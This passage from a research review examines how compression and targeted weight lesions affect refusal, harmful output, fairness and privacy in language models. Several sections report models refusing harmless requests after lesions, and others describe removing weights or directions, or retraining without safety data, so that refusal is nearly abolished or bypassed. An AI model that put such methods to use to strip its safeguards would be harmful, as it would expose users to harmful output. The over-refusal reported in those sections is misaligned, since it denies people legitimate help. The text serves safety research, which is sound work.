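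Retraining data can have an even larger effect. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) removed whole layers from small models, then retrained the models to repair them. Removing the layers reduced refusals of unsafe prompts in every model family. The original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones, and both rates returned to about those levels when the retraining data included safety examples. Under a different plan that left out safety examples, the retrained model refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones.

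Most of that difference comes from a higher threshold for refusing. In signal detection terms, the model's sensitivity fell only from about 1.9 to 1.6, while its threshold rose from −0.95 to 0.78. The model could still tell unsafe prompts from harmless ones fairly well but was much less ready to refuse.

Some quantization methods also retrain the model, and *Q-resafe* (2025) tested several of them on different data. Even with its own method, which aims to restore safety, attack success rose by 1.5 and 0.9 points after training on ordinary conversations, but by 13.3 and 5.5 points after training on ten examples that gave the model a new identity.

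Calibration can't be the whole explanation, because the plain rounding in Kaya's experiments used no data and still changed refusal in two of three models. But researchers can control the bias it introduces. If refusal fails when the calibration text is general but survives when the sample includes refusals, the first result is only weak evidence that refusal has a fragile mechanism.

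## What do targeted lesions show about which capacities share parameters?

In a targeted lesion, researchers estimate which parameters support one behaviour, remove only those, and check what else changes, whereas compression alters nearly every weight in a model. Targeted lesions give fairly good evidence that refusing a harmful request and writing a harmful answer depend on partly different weights. There is much less evidence on how refusal, fairness, privacy and robustness relate to one another.

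The most thorough experiments come from Hadas Orgad and colleagues in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They compare their method to lesion studies in neuroscience and cite the original reports on the patients HM and KF.

### How to find the weights behind a behaviour

Orgad and colleagues started with 412 harmful requests and a compliant answer to each, which they got from a copy of the model that they had stopped from refusing. For each answer they calculated the loss L, which is high if the model is unlikely to write that answer. They then gave every weight W a score, averaged over all the answers:

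score = W × ∂L/∂W

The gradient ∂L/∂W is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases. Setting the weight to zero changes it by −W, so the loss changes by roughly −W × ∂L/∂W, which is the negative of the score.

A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.4 has a score of −0.2. Removing it would raise the loss by about 0.2 and make the harmful answer less likely, so this weight helps produce the answer. If the gradient were +0.4, the score would be +0.2, and removing the weight would make the answer more likely. Many pruning methods ignore the sign and would treat both weights as equally important. Orgad and colleagues keep the sign and remove only weights with strongly negative scores.

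Some weights contribute to harmful answers only because they contribute to answers of every kind. To spare these, Orgad and colleagues also score the weights on 412 ordinary requests, this time ignoring the sign of the score, and take the highest scorers off the list. They then set the weights left on the list to zero, which is about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the model, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion.

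The score only estimates the effect of removing a weight, because a gradient describes tiny changes and removal is a large one. If two weights are redundant with each other, both may score near zero even though removing both would do serious damage. The score can suggest which weights matter, but confirming that they do requires removing them.

### What the lesion damaged

When a model refuses every harmful request, we can't tell whether it could have answered them. Orgad and colleagues therefore tested their models with several techniques that bypass refusal. A classifier scored each reply from 0 (a refusal or nothing useful) to 1 (a full and specific answer).

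The lesion reduced the average score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 0.55 to 0.04 on requests from AdvBench, the list also used to choose the weights. The model's accuracy on trivia questions fell only from 68% to 64%. On a separate list of 150 requests, with the strongest method of bypassing refusal, Llama's score fell less, from 0.67 to 0.35, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 still scored 0.46 after its lesion. The removed weights matter, but the models could still produce a good deal of harmful text without them.

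Two controls show that the choice of weights mattered. Orgad and colleagues removed random weights, matched for number and size within each matrix, and neither harmful output nor general ability changed. Keeping the chosen weights and removing the next-ranked ones instead also reduced harmful output, but by less, especially in the Qwen models. The ranking is therefore informative, but there is no sharp boundary between the weights that support harmful answers and the rest.

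The lesion also transferred between kinds of harm. For example, Orgad and colleagues chose weights using only malware requests that did not involve stealing personal data, then tested the model on requests to violate someone's privacy. Harmful answers became much rarer in almost every such pairing. The lists of weights for different harms overlapped substantially with each other but almost not at all with a list for trivia questions.

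The weights behind this broad transfer seem to support something a little wider than harmful content, because the lesion also changed how the models answered harmless questions about money. Llama fully answered 86% of these questions before the lesion and 12% afterwards, while its outright refusals rose from 2% to 70%. The Qwen models still answered most of them, but the 14-billion-parameter model now apologised first in 73% of its replies and the 32-billion-parameter model in 46%, which neither had done before. Orgad and colleagues expected some spillover, since models learn to refuse certain financial requests, such as those about insider trading. They also point out that over-refusal can't fully explain the drop in harmful output, which also occurred in models that could no longer refuse.

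When Orgad and colleagues applied the same method to the weights behind trivia answers, trivia accuracy and harmful output fell roughly in proportion. They reasonably conclude that their method can't isolate every ability. But the result also suggests that a harmful answer needs factual knowledge plus something else, so that removing the knowledge impairs both abilities while removing the other component leaves the knowledge intact. HM's case supported a similar theory of memory before anyone had described KF.

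### Separability depends on training and size

The weights behind harmful answers are easier to separate in some models than in others. Orgad and colleagues traced how this changes during the training of OLMo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from successive stages. The table gives the largest reduction in harmful output they achieved without lowering trivia accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. They ran the test with refusal disabled only on the last three checkpoints.

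| Stage of training | Refusal bypassed | Refusal also disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Basic training on text | 47% | |
| Further training on selected text | 55% | |
| Training on long texts | 78% | |
| Training on example conversations | 82% | 39% |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 98% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

After training on example conversations, most of the apparent separation came from refusal. The lesion made the model more likely to refuse, and much of the benefit vanished when the model couldn't refuse. From the next training stage on, the lesion worked even when the model couldn't refuse. Orgad and colleagues think alignment training reorganises the weights, but they say it would take a controlled experiment to separate this from the effect of more training in general, because later copies have also had more training of every kind.

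Whether capacities can be separated also depends on model size. In tests on the Qwen-2.5 family, they did not separate at 1.5 billion parameters, separated with significant drawbacks at 7 billion, and separated most clearly at 14 and 32 billion. This complicates using compression as a lesion, because most compression studies so far used models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and two capacities could fail together in a small model but still be separable in a large one.

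### Refusing a request and answering it

Orgad and colleagues base their claim of a double dissociation on two opposite lesions. One removes the weights that help produce harmful answers. The other removes weights that suppress those answers and nearly abolishes refusal. The harmfulness scores in the first two rows come from tests that bypass refusal.

| | Llama 8B: harmfulness | Llama 8B: refusals | Qwen 14B: harmfulness | Qwen 14B: refusals |
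|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.55 | 85% | 0.17 | 100% |
| Weights for harmful answers removed | 0.04 | 99% | 0.00 | 100% |
| Weights for refusal removed | 0.73 | 6% | 0.78 | 4% |

Each lesion impairs one behaviour and leaves the other at least as strong. But on a state-trace plot, the three versions of each model lie on a single falling curve, because versions that refuse more never write more harmful text. A single readiness to comply, like the refusal dial described earlier, could therefore explain every number in the table.

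Applying both lesions at once gives better evidence. When Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal and also removed the weights for harmful answers, the models often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text, neither refusing nor complying. This is hard to explain if both lesions only changed a single readiness to comply. Adding a random lesion instead left harmful output unchanged, so the incoherence wasn't just due to more damage. Writing a harmful answer seems to need something that refusing does not. The reverse also holds, since models with only refusal disabled readily wrote harmful answers.

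Refusal also appeared to be more localised than harmful answers, but the comparison isn't fair. Removing refusal weights from only five to seven neighbouring layers, 11% to 16% of the model, had the full effect on refusal, while removing weights from a single quarter of a model never had the full effect on harmful answers. For this test, Orgad and colleagues chose the refusal weights with an older method that removes about 2,600 times as many, so even the narrow band of layers probably lost hundreds of times more weights than the whole model did in the harmful-answer lesion.

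They conclude that a model that loses the ability to write harmful answers mostly keeps the ability to recognise and explain harm. Llama still recognised all the harmful requests, but it also called 32% of harmless requests harmful, up from 2%. Removing the refusal weights had a similar side effect in Llama, and it reduced the share of harmful requests that Qwen recognised from 99% to 63%. Refusal is therefore less cleanly separated from recognising harm than from producing harmful output.

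Refusal prevents a model from writing harmful content, but writing such content is not itself one of the four alignment capacities. The dissociation between the two is therefore evidence about how refusal works, not about whether refusal shares weights with fairness, privacy or robustness.

### Why separate lists don't imply separate mechanisms

Another way to look for shared parameters, without lesions, is to compare lists of the weights important to each capacity. Orgad and colleagues compared their lists for writing harmful answers, refusing, explaining harm and detecting it. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Every value was below 0.033, so they call the lists largely disjoint.

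That overlap is small, but it can be far larger than chance. Two lists of 80,000 weights with an index of 0.033 would share about 5,100 weights, while two random lists of that length, drawn from 8 billion weights, would share about one. Important weights probably cluster in certain matrices, which would raise the figure expected by chance. For refusal and harmful answers, the overlap had to be low, because Orgad and colleagues took their main set of refusal weights from the opposite end of the same ranking, and no weight can be at both ends.

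Lists can also be disjoint when two capacities rely on all the same weights. Suppose that six weights support both refusal and fairness, to different degrees:

| Weight | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance for refusal | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Importance for fairness | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The three most important weights for refusal are a, b and c, and for fairness they are d, e and f. The lists don't overlap, but if importance is additive, removing a, b and c destroys 15/21 (71%) of refusal and 6/21 (29%) of fairness. Qwen showed a similar effect when removing the weights for explaining harm raised its harmfulness score from 0.17 to 0.51 with refusal bypassed, although those weights barely overlapped with the other lists. Orgad and colleagues suggest that some of them also contribute to refusal without ranking near the top for it.

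They give another example that may be less striking than it looks. In Llama, their refusal weights and those from the older method overlapped by only 0.02%, yet removing either set had similar effects. If that figure is a Jaccard index, it is high for sets of such different sizes. One set is about 2,600 times as large as the other, so the index could not exceed 1/2,600, or 0.038%, even if the larger set contained all of the smaller one. An index of 0.02% would mean that the larger set contained about half of the smaller one.

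The opposite mistake is to infer a shared mechanism from lists that overlap. If the score ignores the sign, a weight can rank high for two capacities without supporting either:

| What the weight does | Fairness after removal | Privacy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Supports both | Falls | Falls |
| Hinders both | Rises | Rises |
| Supports fairness, hinders privacy | Falls | Rises |

All three kinds of weight would be on both lists, but only the first is part of a mechanism that fairness and privacy both need. To find out which kind a weight is, one has to remove it and measure both capacities.

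### Do fairness and privacy share weights or suffer from the same ones?

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Tug of War Within*, removed weights that ranked high for both fairness and privacy, and both scores rose. They began with the problem that training a model to handle privacy better made it worse at fairness. In Qwen2 7B, training on privacy examples raised the privacy score from 74% to 83% but lowered the fairness score from 67% to 36%. They suspected that the two capacities depend on some of the same "neurons" (their word for single weights) and that training pulls these in conflicting directions.

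They scored each weight much as Orgad and colleagues did, but ignored the sign. They then took the weights that ranked high for both fairness and privacy, spared any that also mattered for ordinary requests, and set the others to zero. For comparison, they trained all the weights of other copies on equal numbers of fairness and privacy examples. The scores are the percentages of sensitive questions that a judge model thought each copy handled appropriately:

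| | Fairness: original | Fairness: trained | Fairness: weights removed | Privacy: original | Privacy: trained | Privacy: weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 66.8 | 54.2 | 75.0 | 74.1 | 79.0 | 84.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 | 55.7 | 63.4 | 66.4 | 77.9 | 71.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 55.0 | 40.5 | 57.8 | 37.6 | 53.0 | 44.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 73.9 | 54.8 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 67.6 | 84.3 |

Removing the chosen weights raised both the fairness and privacy scores in all four models, while removing random weights did not. This is good evidence that the chosen weights affect both capacities. They apparently hindered both, which suggests a shared source of interference rather than a mechanism that supports fairness and privacy. Both scores should have fallen if the capacities needed these weights, and one should have fallen if the weights helped one capacity at the expense of the other.

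Qian and colleagues explain the gain with information theory. They argue that removing weights common to both capacities makes the internal activations for fairness questions and privacy questions less dependent on each other, and they measured such a decrease in all four models. It is unclear what that measurement means, because the two kinds of question are separate inputs. Unless each fairness question naturally pairs with a privacy question, there is no dependence to reduce. Even a real decrease wouldn't explain why both scores went up.

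A simpler explanation is that the lesion made the models more likely to refuse. Both tests reward a model for declining sensitive questions, and the altered Qwen model used phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" more often. When asked which ethnic group it considered "backward", it replied that it couldn't discuss politics, which avoids a stereotype but doesn't show that the model recognised one. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a model is aware of an issue or merely oversensitive to it. Their tests of general ability wouldn't resolve this, because most are multiple-choice or classification tasks that give a model little opportunity to refuse.

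The lesion by Orgad and colleagues also made models more cautious, and they concluded that some of the weights they removed normally restrain refusal. Qian and colleagues may have found the same kind of weights. If so, a lesion meant to show what fairness and privacy have in common would mostly have shown that both tests depend on refusal.

The original conflict may not be specific to fairness and privacy either. Fairness fell in all four trained models even though half of the training examples were about fairness. In a separate experiment, training Qwen2 on privacy also lowered its score on toxic requests from 67% to 45%. Further training often weakens a model's safeguards, whatever the subject, and that alone could have produced the apparent conflict.

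For each matrix they altered in Mistral, Qian and colleagues listed the top 0.00005% of weights for fairness and for privacy. Each matrix has about 58.7 million weights, so each list had about 29. They write that they suppressed about 30 weights per matrix, which, taken literally, would mean that the two lists were practically identical. More likely, 30 is an upper limit and the actual overlap was smaller.

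### Protecting weights instead of removing them

One can also run the experiment in reverse, by protecting the weights that seem to support a capacity and damaging the rest. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) do this in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, and it is the closest link between targeted lesions and compression. They measure how sensitive each weight is by squaring its gradient, and then calculate

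total score = (fairness sensitivity − general sensitivity) + (safety sensitivity − general sensitivity)

The 60% of weights with the highest totals stay at 16 bits, and AWQ quantizes the others to 4 bits.

In their main analysis, Al Hakim and colleagues don't measure how much the fairness-critical and safety-critical weights overlap. The overlap can't be worked out from the total score, because a weight that scores 1.0 for fairness and 0 for safety gets the same total as one that scores 0.5 for each. Separate lists of this length would also be hard to interpret, because two lists that each contain 60% of the weights must share at least 20% of all weights, and would share 36% by chance.

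The protected models often did better than the standard AWQ copies, sometimes by more than undoing the damage from rounding could explain. The original Llama 3.1 8B gave safe replies to 15% of harmful requests in Korean. Standard AWQ reduced this to 10%, and the protected copy reached 66%. Undoing the damage would only bring the figure back to 15%, so some new effect of the partial rounding must have made the model safer, or at least more likely to refuse. This fits Kaya's finding that the exact pattern of rounding errors can make refusal more or less likely. A copy with a random 60% of its weights protected would show whether the choice of weights mattered.

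There is one hint that safety and fairness use separate parameters. Al Hakim and colleagues also protected weights that another method had chosen for safety alone. With 20% of its weights protected this way, Llama gave harmful replies to 3.4% of the requests on one list, compared with 6.0% under standard AWQ. It scored 0.730 on a fairness test that involves judging whether comments are toxic, no better than the 0.732 under standard AWQ. Protecting safety therefore seemed not to help fairness. But on another list of harmful requests, the rate of harmful replies didn't improve either (9.3% against 9.0%), so this is very weak evidence.

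### Separate directions and shared subspaces

The lesions described so far removed or protected individual weights. Other researchers have looked for separate directions in a model's activations, and two of their results seem to conflict. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found one direction for whether a request is harmful and another for whether to refuse it. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless requests as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction usually made models refuse without changing their judgement of the request.

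This is causal evidence, because Zhao and colleagues changed the activations and observed the effect. However, some of the tests ask the model to choose between "No" and "Certainly". According to an online discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a model pushed towards refusal sometimes declines to give a judgement when it isn't forced to choose.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a separate safety component in the weights and found none. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its aligned version, and took the strongest directions of this change from alignment training as their candidate "safety subspace", a set of directions that would affect safety and little else. They then trained aligned models on either maths problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new weight change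 that lay within the subspace.

Compared with random directions, the subspace strengthened the effects of both the harmful answers and the maths. A subspace specific to safety should have preserved the effect of the harmful answers more than that of the maths. Ponkshe and colleagues also trained models on a mixture with 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the resulting change that lay within the subspace. Harmfulness and maths accuracy fell together. They found similar results in five Llama and Qwen models, and when they built the subspace from safety training alone.

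Both findings can be right. A subspace made from the strongest directions of change mostly reflects whatever changed the weights most, and a few tens of thousands of scattered weights, like those Orgad and colleagues removed, would hardly affect it. Ponkshe and colleagues also examined activations, and found that two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with maths prompts. But a single decisive direction would hardly change their measure of overlap. If two kinds of prompt each use 100 directions and share 99 of them, the overlap is 0.99, even if the last direction determines whether the model refuses.

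Harmfulness and refusal could also have separate directions that depend on the same weights, much as two independent quantities shared both neurons in the earlier example. That may be why Zhao and colleagues could trigger refusal without changing a model's judgement of harm, while Orgad and colleagues impaired the recognition of harm when they removed refusal weights.

The two approaches also support different causal claims. Orgad and colleagues show that the weights they identify are necessary for much of a model's harmful output, but say they aren't sufficient. The model collapses if all its other weights are removed. By contrast, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) describes the refusal direction, which quantization barely moves, as both necessary and sufficient. Erasing it stops most refusals, and adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests. This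 is a weaker sense of "sufficient", because the rest of the model is still intact when the direction is added.

*HARC* (2026) presents a training method that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions, and reports better safety with no loss of general ability. Directions that are separate in one model may therefore be coupled in another.

### Which pairs remain untested

The most direct test of whether two capacities share weights has three steps. One removes the weights for the first capacity and measures both, does the same with the weights for the second, and then compares the damage. Orgad and colleagues did this for refusing and writing harmful content. None of these studies has done it for any two of the four alignment capacities:

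| Pair | What researchers have done | What they have not done |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and fairness | Removed weights that rank high for both | Removed the weights for each one separately |
| Privacy and refusal | Removed weights that rank high for both privacy and toxic requests | Removed the weights for each one separately |
| Fairness and refusal | Protected weights for both during quantization | Removed or protected each set and measured both capacities with the same method |
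| Robustness and any of the others | Nothing | Any targeted lesion |

The entry for privacy and refusal comes from another experiment by Qian and colleagues. Removing the weights common to both raised Qwen2's privacy score from 74% to 82% and its score on toxic requests from 67% to 72%. Again, we would expect these increases if the lesion just made the model decline more often.

Orgad and colleagues found transfer from malware to privacy violations, but this doesn't fill the gap either. They measured whether a model would help someone invade another person's privacy. A model might refuse to do that and still leak an email address it had memorised.

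Robustness is probably missing from the targeted lesions because it is harder to target. For refusal, researchers can collect typical refusals and identify the weights that make them more likely. Robustness has no typical reply, and the weights that matter for altered sentences would mostly be the ones that matter for the task itself.

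## How would one design a compression study that could separate the mechanisms?

A better study would damage the same models in many ways, test all four capacities in every copy, and compare the results with a prediction made in advance. Most of these methods already exist in compression research or older lesion research, but none of the studies described so far combines them.

### Several kinds of compression

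The study needs at least one method each from quantization, pruning and low-rank factorization. With only one method, the pattern of lost capacities might reflect the method more than the model.

Researchers who damaged artificial networks often assumed that the kind of damage made little difference, as Bullinaria and Chater had found. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, tested that assumption on a network that learns the names, descriptions and appearance of 48 objects. They trained 20 copies on each of two similar sets of objects, then damaged every copy ten times at each level of severity and tested how well it named animals and artefacts:

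| Damage | First set of objects | Second set of objects |
|---|---|---|
| Random connections cut | Both impaired equally | Artefacts slightly worse |
| Random noise added to all weights | Animals worse | Animals slightly worse |

On the second set, the two kinds of damage had opposite effects, although the network has no separate part for animals or for artefacts. The two sets differed mainly in the number of features per animal, about 42 in the first and 36 in the second. Guest and colleagues reproduced the first set's results by giving the animals in the second set more features. Much of the pattern therefore came from the training data.

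In another network, which goes through the steps of making tea or coffee, four of five kinds of damage produced the same errors. So nobody can know in advance whether two compression methods will have different effects. Even different effects would not be enough to show separate mechanisms. Guest and colleagues recommend varying the network, the training data and the damage one at a time to find out which one causes the difference.

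A second method also adds little if it does the same damage as the first, as rounding and mild pruning nearly did in Duan's comparison of features. To check for this, one can measure the overlap and compare it with chance. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* does this for lesions of attention heads, the components that carry information between words. If two lesions remove L₁ and L₂ of a model's N heads at random, they should share L₁ × L₂ / N of them. Across 13 pairs of lesions that each produced a different type of aphasia, the lesions shared 517 heads, compared with 165 expected by chance. Part of the excess came from how the method breaks ties between heads. Compression changes nearly every weight, so one could instead compare the 1% of weights that each method distorts most. In a model with 8 billion weights, two such lists would share about 800,000 by chance.

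### Several strengths of each

Testing only one compression strength can make a capacity look immune when it would fail under heavier damage. When Guest and colleagues shrank all the weights in the tea and coffee network by the same factor, coffee-making failed once the weights fell below 88% of their original size, but tea-making failed only below 49%. Someone who tested only at 70% would have found coffee-making lost and tea-making intact, even though the same weights do both.

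Testing each method at four strengths, from no measurable loss to obvious failure, would give it a visible curve on a state-trace plot. Pruning may need more closely spaced strengths, because *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) describes quantization errors as building up smoothly and the effects of pruning as changing abruptly. However, its pruning tests covered only 10% and 20% of weights, and two levels are too few to establish the shape of a curve.

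The right range also depends on the model. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, damage to one component of a single layer caused language symptoms in models with about a billion parameters but no detectable symptoms in one with 7 billion.

### Repeated lesions and random ones

The results from any single compressed copy could be a fluke, so the study should make perhaps ten copies with each method at each strength. Methods that use calibration data give a new copy whenever the sample changes. Plain rounding gives the same copy every time, but the study can use random rounding instead. On a grid with a spacing of 0.10, a weight of 0.33 would become 0.30 seven times in ten and 0.40 three times in ten. This doubles the average squared error, so these copies should be grouped separately from the plainly rounded ones.

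The study also needs copies with random errors of the same total size as those from compression. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) warns that generic disturbances such as weight noise may be enough to weaken a model's safety behaviour. If random errors lower refusal as much as quantization does, refusal is probably just fragile, and we learn nothing more about its mechanism from the particular errors quantization causes. Kaya used six such controls, which was too few.

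A study could compress a model with three methods at four strengths and make ten copies for each combination, for 120 compressed copies. Adding 40 random controls brings the total to 160. If each copy answers 500 questions on each of four tests, the study would produce 320,000 replies. This is a lot but not unrealistic, since *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* scored 112,426 outputs from 2,528 lesions.

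### Calibration data as a treatment

The study should vary the content of the calibration data as well as draw new samples of ordinary text. New samples guard against chance results, but every sample of ordinary text may still fail to protect refusal from compression damage.

The content of the calibration data can matter a great deal. *Q-realign* (2026) presents a quantization method meant to restore safety and uses malicious prompts for 75% of its calibration data. With a smaller share of malicious prompts, the 8-bit models became less safe and gained little accuracy.

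A researcher could use this sensitivity to test for shared mechanisms by compressing five copies of a model with the same method and strength, calibrating one on general text and each of the others on examples of a different capacity. If calibrating on refusal examples preserves both refusal and fairness, the two probably rely on some of the same weights. If it preserves only refusal, refusal probably needs some weights that fairness doesn't. Chhabra and Khalili ran a version of this experiment with Wanda, but only for refusal. The fairness examples must not contain refusals, or they would exercise both capacities.

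### Matching on general performance

It is better to compare copies that do equally well on ordinary tasks, because otherwise differences between their scores may only reflect that one copy is more damaged overall. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* takes a similar precaution. It found that damage to attention components produced a different mixture of symptoms than damage to feed-forward components (the other main part of each layer), even among lesions with similar numbers of symptoms.

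Perplexity alone is a poor basis for matching. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) reports that perplexity does not track safety under 4-bit quantization. This could mean that safety has separate mechanisms, or only that perplexity does not measure much of the damage. The first explanation would be more convincing if safety still differed between models that were also matched on factual knowledge, coherence and the ability to follow instructions.

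Exact matches will be scarce, so it also helps to know how closely two scores normally go together. Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, studied this in 157 patients who named objects and actions. If the two abilities were unrelated, about 79 patients would have been above average on one and below average on the other. Only 20 were, because the scores correlated at 0.84.

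With a correlation r, and both scores in standard deviations from their averages, the gap between a patient's two scores has a standard deviation of

√(2 × (1 − r)) = √(2 × 0.16) = 0.57

Someone who scores 2 standard deviations below average on both tasks is a severe case but has no gap between the scores. Someone who scores 0.8 above average on one and 0.8 below on the other has a gap of 1.6, which is 2.8 times the usual size. This is much more surprising, even though neither score is extreme. Bates and colleagues draw an ellipse around the typical combinations of scores and look for patients outside it.

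The 120 compressed copies could serve as the reference group in place of patients. The mix of copies matters, because an ordinary pruned copy would look unusual in a group that was nearly all quantized. Noisy tests lower the correlation and make chance differences look like dissociations. The ellipse also relies on scores following a bell curve, which they may not do if most compressed models keep nearly all their refusals and a few lose nearly all of them.

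### All four capacities in the same aligned models

The study should run all four tests on every copy. If one study measures refusal and another measures privacy, the lesions will differ in unrecorded ways. The original models should be chat models with alignment training, because a base model has few trained refusals to lose. They should come from several families, in case the pattern depends on one model's training data. Some should have at least 14 billion parameters, because Orgad and colleagues found capacities easier to separate at that size.

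One would also check that the scores can dissociate in both directions. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, set out to compare comprehension and production in small language models by damaging them. A model passed the comprehension test if it gave the right word a higher probability than a wrong one, and the production test if it wrote the right word. But a model that always writes its most probable word writes the right one only if that word is more probable than every alternative, including the wrong word in the comprehension test, so by definition no model could pass production and fail comprehension. Both scores also contained the probability of the right word, which made them move together whatever the damage. Saldaña Ulloa withdrew the comparison.

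The analysis needs to be tested on data where the answer is known. *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* does this for brain lesions, with 41 simulated cases in which one region matters and 50 in which two do. For compression, one could simulate scores from a single process with realistic noise and count how often the analysis wrongly detects two processes.

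### An invented example with five lesions

Suppose that researchers compress a chat model in five ways and test each copy on 500 harmful requests and 500 fairness questions. These numbers are invented:

| Lesion | Harmful requests refused | Fair answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% |
| 2 | 85% | 84% |
| 3 | 60% | 75% |
| 4 | 30% | 62% |
| 5 | 45% | 86% |

On a state-trace plot, the first four lesions lie on one rising curve, so a single process could explain them. The fifth doesn't fit that curve. A straight line between lesions 3 and 4 would put fairness at about 68% for a copy that refuses 45% of requests, but lesion 5 scores 86%. Compared with lesion 3, lesion 5 is 15 points worse at refusal and 11 points better at fairness.

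To see whether chance could explain this, divide each difference by its standard error:

refusal: 0.15 / √(0.60 × 0.40 / 500 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 500) = 4.8

fairness: 0.11 / √(0.75 × 0.25 / 500 + 0.86 × 0.14 / 500) = 4.4

If the errors are independent, both differences are far too large to be chance, even after allowing for the ten possible pairs among the five lesions. Lesions 1 and 3 also differ clearly on both tests, with both scores changing in the same direction. Together, these differences form a reversed association, which rules out a single process with monotone effects on both scores.

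But those standard errors reflect only the choice of test questions. If new calibration samples shifted each score with a standard deviation of 6 points, which seems plausible given how much fairness varied in Hong and colleagues' results, the two ratios would fall to about 1.7 and 1.2, and the result would no longer be convincing. Averaging over ten copies each of lesion 3 and lesion 5 would raise the ratios to about 3.6 and 3.0.

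Even then, refusal and fairness might depend on all the same processes to different degrees, or lesion 5 might affect only how the model reads one kind of prompt.

A floor effect could produce the same numbers. Ordinarily, a floor just flattens a curve. The trouble starts if a model becomes too damaged to answer and the scoring program counts garbled replies as fair because they name nobody. Suppose that lesion 5 leaves only 40% of the answers readable, and that 65% of those are fair. The fairness score is then

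0.40 × 65% + 0.60 × 100% = 86%

Scoring only the readable answers would move lesion 5 to 65%, which is between lesions 3 and 4 and back on a rising curve. Bates and colleagues had a related problem with patients who scored zero because nobody could test them. They left these patients out of the main analysis, then repeated it with them included and got similar results. A compression study should likewise run its main analysis without the incoherent copies, then repeat it with them included.

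An impure score, one that depends on more than one ability, is harder to detect. The fairness questions require careful reading as well as avoiding stereotypes. If lesions 1 to 4 all impair reading and lesion 5 doesn't, the model with lesion 5 will score well on fairness almost regardless of how the lesion affected stereotyping. The study would correctly find two processes, but they would be refusal and reading comprehension. One check is to compare scores on the BBQ questions in which the story gives the answer. If the model with lesion 5 has the same advantage there, reading is the more likely explanation.

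### Damaging parts in combination

Compressing the whole model doesn't show which parts a capacity depends on, and damaging one part at a time can miss parts that can compensate for each other. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) found that silencing one neuron in a small network that plays Space Invaders had almost no effect on the score, but cutting that neuron's connection to itself did more harm than any other single lesion.

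The neuron represents "no action", and its connection to itself keeps its activity low. When that connection was cut, input from another neuron activated it so strongly that the player froze. Cutting that input as well restored normal play, which single lesions alone could not have revealed.

Game-theoretic lesion mapping handles such cases by damaging parts in combination. *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks* introduced the method, which treats the parts as players in a team and calculates each one's Shapley value. This value is the average change in the network's score when the part is added, taken over every possible order of adding the parts to an empty network.

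Here is an invented model with two parts, P and Q:

| Parts left intact | Refusal | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 90% | 80% |
| P only | 90% | 80% |
| Q only | 90% | 40% |
| Neither | 10% | 40% |

Either P or Q is enough for refusal, but fairness needs P. Someone who removed only P would see fairness fall and refusal survive, and would probably conclude that P plays no role in refusal. In the Shapley calculation, P adds 80 points to refusal if it is added first and nothing if it is added second, for an average of 40. Q also averages 40 for refusal. For fairness, P averages 40 and Q averages 0. P therefore contributes equally to both capacities, which removing P alone would not show.

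Fakhar and Hilgetag also measure how two parts interact by taking what the pair contributes together and subtracting what each contributes when the other is missing. For refusal this is 80 − 80 − 80 = −80, and the negative sign means the parts are redundant.

The drawback is that n parts have 2ⁿ combinations. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, divided each half of the brain into eight regions, so they needed scores for 256 combinations for each half. They had 77 patients with damage on the left and 72 with damage on the right, and used machine learning to predict the missing scores. With the type of predictor they recommend, training on the exact size of each lesion and training only on whether a region counted as damaged gave practically unrelated rankings of the regions (rank correlations of −0.21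 and −0.05).

Such predictions are unnecessary with language models. One could divide a model into four blocks of layers, split each block into attention and feed-forward components, and compress any combination of the eight parts while leaving the rest at full precision. One could then make and test all 256 versions. This would also confine the damage to known parts of the model, which compressing the whole model does not do.

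For finer divisions, researchers can sample combinations instead. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues did this in *Who Does What in Deep Learning* (2025) using Mixtral, a language model with 256 "experts", subnetworks that each process only some of the text. They estimated how much each expert contributed to arithmetic, identifying languages and recalling capital cities, then correlated the contributions between tasks. In the first six layers, the same experts mattered for all the tasks. In later layers, the correlations stayed high within each of the three domains but fell sharply between them.

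The same calculation for refusal, fairness, privacy and robustness would come close to showing which capacities share parts. It would need some care, because one early expert in Mixtral mattered far more than the rest of its layer in all three domains, and a single extreme value can produce a high correlation by itself. Dixit and colleagues also found a good deal of redundancy. Removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic harmed the model's accuracy on maths problems about as much as removing one of the most important experts.

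### Predicting the damage in advance

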